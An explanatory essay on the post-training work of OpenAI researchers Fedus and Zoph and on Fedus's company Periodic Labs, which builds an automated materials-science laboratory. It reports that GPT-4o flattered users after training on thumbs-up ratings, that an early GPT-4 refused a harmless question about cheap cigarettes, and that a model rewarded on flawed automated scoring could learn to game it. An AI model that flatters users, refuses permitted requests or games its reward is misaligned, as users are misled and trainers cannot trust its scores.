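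According to The Verge, ChatGPT's security was still untested two weeks before launch, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to test it. Jan Leike, who co-led alignment on GPT-4, left OpenAI in 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" there. He was criticising the company as a whole and didn't single out Zoph's team.

The most direct test of the case for user feedback came after both men had left. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened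 the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

So user ratings have the same weakness that Fedus sees in trainers' comparisons, because both record what somebody liked. More of this data can make a model reliably better at pleasing people, and that would appear as progress in a scaling law fitted to the data.

The episode is less clear evidence about early release. Public use exposed the fault quickly, as Fedus would expect. But some of OpenAI's testers had already said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Its release process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and a better internal check could have caught the problem before it reached any users.

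### Safety work within post-training

Zoph has described post-training mostly as a broad practical job. On his personal web page, he wrote that his team at OpenAI worked on "alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, Search, multi-modality and much more". In January 2025, he and Schulman gave a seminar at Stanford, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training*. The abstract lists alignment problems, conversational behaviour and large-scale deployment as challenges of post-training (Schulman and Zoph, 2025).

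That job included safety work, for example on GPT-4. Ordinary preference training had left an early version both too permissive and too cautious. It gave some help to a user who asked how to make a bomb, and it refused to tell another where to find cheap cigarettes. To fix this, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade answers against written rules. It put each answer in a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe and helpful reply. During reinforcement learning, the assistant earned rewards for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

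With this and other changes, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard test, it produced toxic language 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. People could still get around the safeguards with cleverly written prompts. Zoph was one of 14 people credited for work on refusals, under Heidecke and Zhang, so the method isn't his alone. Credits like these don't show what either man thinks about catastrophic risk or regulation.

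### Can dangerous abilities appear without warning?

Shortly before they worked on ChatGPT, Zoph and Fedus co-authored *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which includes a discussion of risk. Jason Wei, then at Google, was its first author. He and his 15 co-authors called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

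Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way. In one test they cited, larger GPT-3 models repeated common falsehoods more often than smaller ones. They also described dangers that might appear only in future models, including hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford challenged the idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. For example, a five-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token then rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 8% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked much smoother. They also found that over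 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

Wei's team had partly anticipated this, acknowledging in their paper that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual progress. They called this an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on classification tasks. Schaeffer's team answered that the usual score for multiple-choice questions is abrupt too. Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that people often care about all-or-nothing scoring, since a nearly correct answer to an arithmetic problem is still wrong.

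The objection weakens the claim that large models change suddenly inside, but it does less to weaken the warning about risk. A harmful task with many steps may also require every step to be right, so a model could go from useless to dangerous over a small range of sizes even if each underlying skill improved smoothly. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's capabilities from much smaller models, so developers can forecast some capabilities when they know what to measure, but a smooth trend doesn't help them foresee a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

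## Why did Fedus leave to found Periodic Labs, and what has it done?

Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025, about five months after taking over post-training. He gave his reasons that autumn on a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, an episode that The Cognitive Revolution republished. He called chatbots a great milestone but saw the technology's purpose as speeding up science and physical engineering. He said language models had learned to reason, and reinforcement learning worked well when given a lot of computing power. Physics looked to him like the right place to start because experiments give clear answers fairly quickly and simulators already exist for many physical systems.

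Fedus's co-founder is Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-wrote *Revisiting ResNets* and later led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. Cubuk had his own reasons for leaving. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), he said that theory and simulation aren't enough in solid-state physics, and that it was proving hard to build a laboratory inside a big software company. He also wanted physicists and language-model researchers to work together, which they rarely do.

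Fedus and Cubuk met around 2017 in a Google gym, where Cubuk was trying to flip a tyre too heavy for one person. He went looking for the strongest person he could find, who was "either Barret or Liam", and found Liam. That is Zoph's only appearance in the founding story, and he has no known part in Periodic Labs.

Over the years, Fedus and Cubuk often talked about quantum mechanics and superconductors. Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, traces the company to one such conversation in about March 2025. According to 机器之心, they had been discussing GNoME, a DeepMind project of Cubuk's that predicted new crystals. GNoME used active learning, in which the results of each round of calculations help choose the next round, but it had no language model. They thought active learning should be combined with a language model and a real laboratory.

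### How the loop works

Periodic wants to build what it calls an AI scientist. The plan runs in a loop:

1. A language model reads the literature and proposes a material, with a recipe for making it.
2. Simulations based on quantum mechanics estimate whether the atoms would hold together in the proposed arrangement, and what properties the material would have.
3. Robots mix powders of existing materials and heat them in a furnace.
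4. Instruments measure what came out.
5. The measurement becomes the reward. Training makes the choices that led to a good result more likely, and the team corrects the simulator wherever it disagrees with the experiment.

Step 3 is less exotic than it sounds. Cubuk compared the robot it needs to one that makes coffee at San Francisco airport.

Fedus describes the last step as replacing the graders that check a model's maths or code with a physical grader. This is also his solution to the weakness of early reward models, which couldn't tell whether an answer was correct.

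The company starts with a pre-trained model and adds knowledge through mid-training, which continues the text-prediction stage on new material such as crystal structures, simulation results and accounts of how someone made a substance. It then uses reinforcement learning, and the physicists help decide what to reward. One of them called a model's reasoning all wrong because it should have been at a higher level, in terms of symmetries.

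### Why the published record isn't enough

The founders argue that they need their own laboratory because published data are noisy, failures go unpublished, and a system must act to learn.

To illustrate the noise in published data, Fedus described an engineer who looked up the reported values of a single physical property and found they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk made the same complaint about formation enthalpy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. The published figures are so noisy that a model trained on them can't usefully predict the next one. Papers also omit details. In the October 2026 podcast that 机器之心 summarised, Fedus said a sentence reporting that a team synthesised a material can leave out a million choices about how the team did it.

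Missing failures bias the data in a different way, because a model trained only on recipes that worked has no examples of where recipes stop working. A reaction that fails at one temperature may succeed at another, so Periodic tries to record the hypothesis, procedure and outcome together. It first asked its scientists to wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory. They didn't like it, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

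The need to act is the most philosophical of the three. Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has read everything, thrown out the inconsistent claims and run its simulations. It would still have several hypotheses that fit, and would need an experiment to choose between them. The company similarly called intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" in its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025).

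Anjney Midha, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who interviewed the founders, asked whether general models might master physics anyway, since they keep improving with scale. Fedus replied that scaling laws hold, but only for the kind of data researchers measure them on. Cubuk added that performance on unfamiliar tasks also improves as a power law, though sometimes with a slope too shallow to be useful.

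To see how much the slope matters, suppose error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the amount of training data. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is about 10 times as much if α = 0.3 and about 10 billion times as much if α = 0.03. These exponents are only illustrative, and the argument for a laboratory depends on how steep the slope turns out to be in materials science.

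In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Midha (2025) wrote that the best models of the time were "objectively terrible" at analysing scientific data. He had tested them at Stanford, but he was also explaining why his firm had invested in the company. A later benchmark from another company, Discovered Materials, gives some support to the founders' view. In *Material Discovery Bench*, models search for new insulating materials that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. All seven models tested found candidates that held up in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run, and it produced the only candidate with a plausible route to synthesis. The benchmark covers one narrow class of materials, so it is weak evidence about the slope in general, but it shows that chemists may have no plausible way to make materials that do well in simulation.

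### A yardstick in kelvin

The company's long-term goal is to find a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. Cubuk said the highest temperature at which any material superconducts at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C, and that beating this record would be an easy way to tell whether Periodic was doing well. Periodic hopes to reach 200 kelvin, or −73 °C. Cubuk thinks such a material would change how people see the universe even before anyone made a product from it.

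There is also a technical reason for the choice. The temperature at which a material starts to superconduct depends mostly on its basic crystal structure, which simulators handle fairly well, whereas many other useful properties depend heavily on defects and grain structure, which simulators don't handle well. Even to get close to the target, the team has to automate both synthesis and measurement, and that automation would be valuable even if the team didn't break the record.

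Periodic doesn't appear to have announced a superconductor of its own yet.

### Money, customers and Neon

Periodic came out of stealth on September 30, 2025, with $300 million in seed funding and roughly 30 staff. Bort says Felicis led the round, but Midha says Andreessen Horowitz did. McKay's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* also names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead and lists Felicis among the other investors. The company's own announcement named Andreessen Horowitz too, so that account is better supported. Jeff Dean, who wrote the 2022 review of sparse models with Fedus and Zoph, invested personally. Bort reported that OpenAI did not invest, although Fedus had said when he left that it planned to.

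In 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks over a much larger deal at a valuation of about $7 billion, according to a headline listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Periodic Labs News & Updates*. It isn't clear whether the deal closed.

Periodic's business plan is to sell assistants to engineers in the semiconductor, space and defence industries. Midha wrote that the company was already helping chip manufacturers with heat dissipation. Cubuk described a prospective customer that spends a lot of time training people to run simulations and wants to automate the simulations. The founders argue that this work requires the same skills as the search for superconductors, because industrial researchers also read documents, run simulations and try things out.

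Periodic's clearest technical result so far is its first model, Periodic Neon, which it released in mid-September 2026. Periodic post-trained the model, which has about a trillion parameters, on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, the usual way to identify what a furnace has produced.

In powder diffraction, an instrument shines X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. Layers of atoms in a crystal produce a peak wherever the reflected waves line up:

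wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin(θ)

Here θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With X-rays that have a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, a common choice, a peak at θ = 15° means the layers are about 0.30 nanometres apart. The heights of the peaks depend on where the atoms sit and how much of each substance is present.

Reading a pattern is much harder than this formula suggests. The powder contains a vast number of tiny crystals, and the measurement combines their signals into a single curve. If the sample is a mixture, the peaks overlap. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) describes the work as a chain of decisions about which structures to consider, which settings to adjust and how to interpret unexplained peaks. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet,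 2026) calls automated identification a major bottleneck for autonomous discovery.

Periodic had the same problem. Fedus said that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could make sense of, and that they asked for help. Neon's task is therefore a sensible one to start with, though others are working on it too. The self-learning agent takes a cheaper approach. It writes down rules from past analyses and reuses them without retraining its language model.

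Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. 机器之心 gives no scores, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The result fits Fedus's view that models are good at what people train them to do. But Periodic's benchmark may well resemble the patterns its own instruments produce, and a test on other laboratories' samples would be better evidence of whether Neon can read diffraction patterns in general.

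### Is a physical reward hard to game?

Models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to score well without doing what their trainers wanted. Cubuk says that a reward from experiments is "hard to hack" because it depends on what happens in real life. The claim is fairly convincing for his examples, such as strength and toughness, because a test can show whether a bar of metal breaks at a certain load.

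It is much less convincing on the question of what a sample is. Two earlier projects that Cubuk worked on had problems with this.

GNoME, published in 2023, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable candidates, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. "Stable" here means roughly that, by calculation, the compound wouldn't lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. A compound can meet this test even if nobody can make it. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in *Chemistry of Materials* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Google DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted structures. That is good evidence that the predictions are often physically right, but it doesn't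 show that the compounds are useful.

The A-Lab dispute matters more for Periodic, because the A-Lab ran much of the same loop. The laboratory was at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Cubuk was one of only two Google DeepMind researchers among the paper's authors, although Bort's TechCrunch story calls it a Google project that created 41 novel compounds. Robots mixed and heated powders for 17 days, aiming at 58 target compounds. Software estimated from each diffraction pattern how much of the target the sample contained. If it was less than half, the system tried another recipe. The paper counted 41 successes.

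In *PRX Energy* in 2024, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues checked the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the samples were probably known compounds. The predictions had put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real furnace, two similar metals often occupy the same positions at random, which produces a disordered material that is frequently already known. Its diffraction pattern can closely resemble that of the predicted material, and the software accepted the match.

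Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the claim that the laboratory had made its target compounds.

These were ordinary mistakes, not reward hacking, because nobody had trained a language model against the A-Lab's score. They should still worry anyone who plans to do so, because a model rewarded for every match the software accepts would learn to propose whatever the software tends to accept, including disordered versions of known compounds. The reward would be wrong even though the experiment was real, because a program interprets the results before they are scored. The same problem would arise if Periodic used Neon to score experiments. Neon would then be a learned reward model, like the ones used to train ChatGPT, but with a different subject and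 a better supply of evidence.

In 2023 a Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature. Other laboratories soon traced a sharp drop in its resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025) reports Cubuk's view that Periodic's instruments would have caught the mistake quickly. That is plausible, since a true superconductor also expels magnetic fields, and a laboratory can test for this as well as for resistance.

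The checks become more important as a laboratory gets faster. If one sample in 10,000 is a real superconductor and a test wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 of every 101 positive results are false. A model trained on those results would learn mostly from errors. A second test with the same error rate would cut the 100 false positives to about one, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, and impurities can distort several measurements at once.

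### Safety

In the 2025 interview, neither founder discusses the dangers of AI that runs experiments. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggests in his introduction that superintelligent systems limited to one field might be safer, because an AI that does physics doesn't need to be good at persuasion. He says the subject doesn't come up in the conversation.

Fedus describes a "kind of takeoff scenario" in which a model gets better and better at writing the code for its own development. He says it still wouldn't cure cancer, because it wouldn't have the necessary knowledge. If he is right, slow experiments limit what such a model could do in the physical world, and automated laboratories would loosen that limit.
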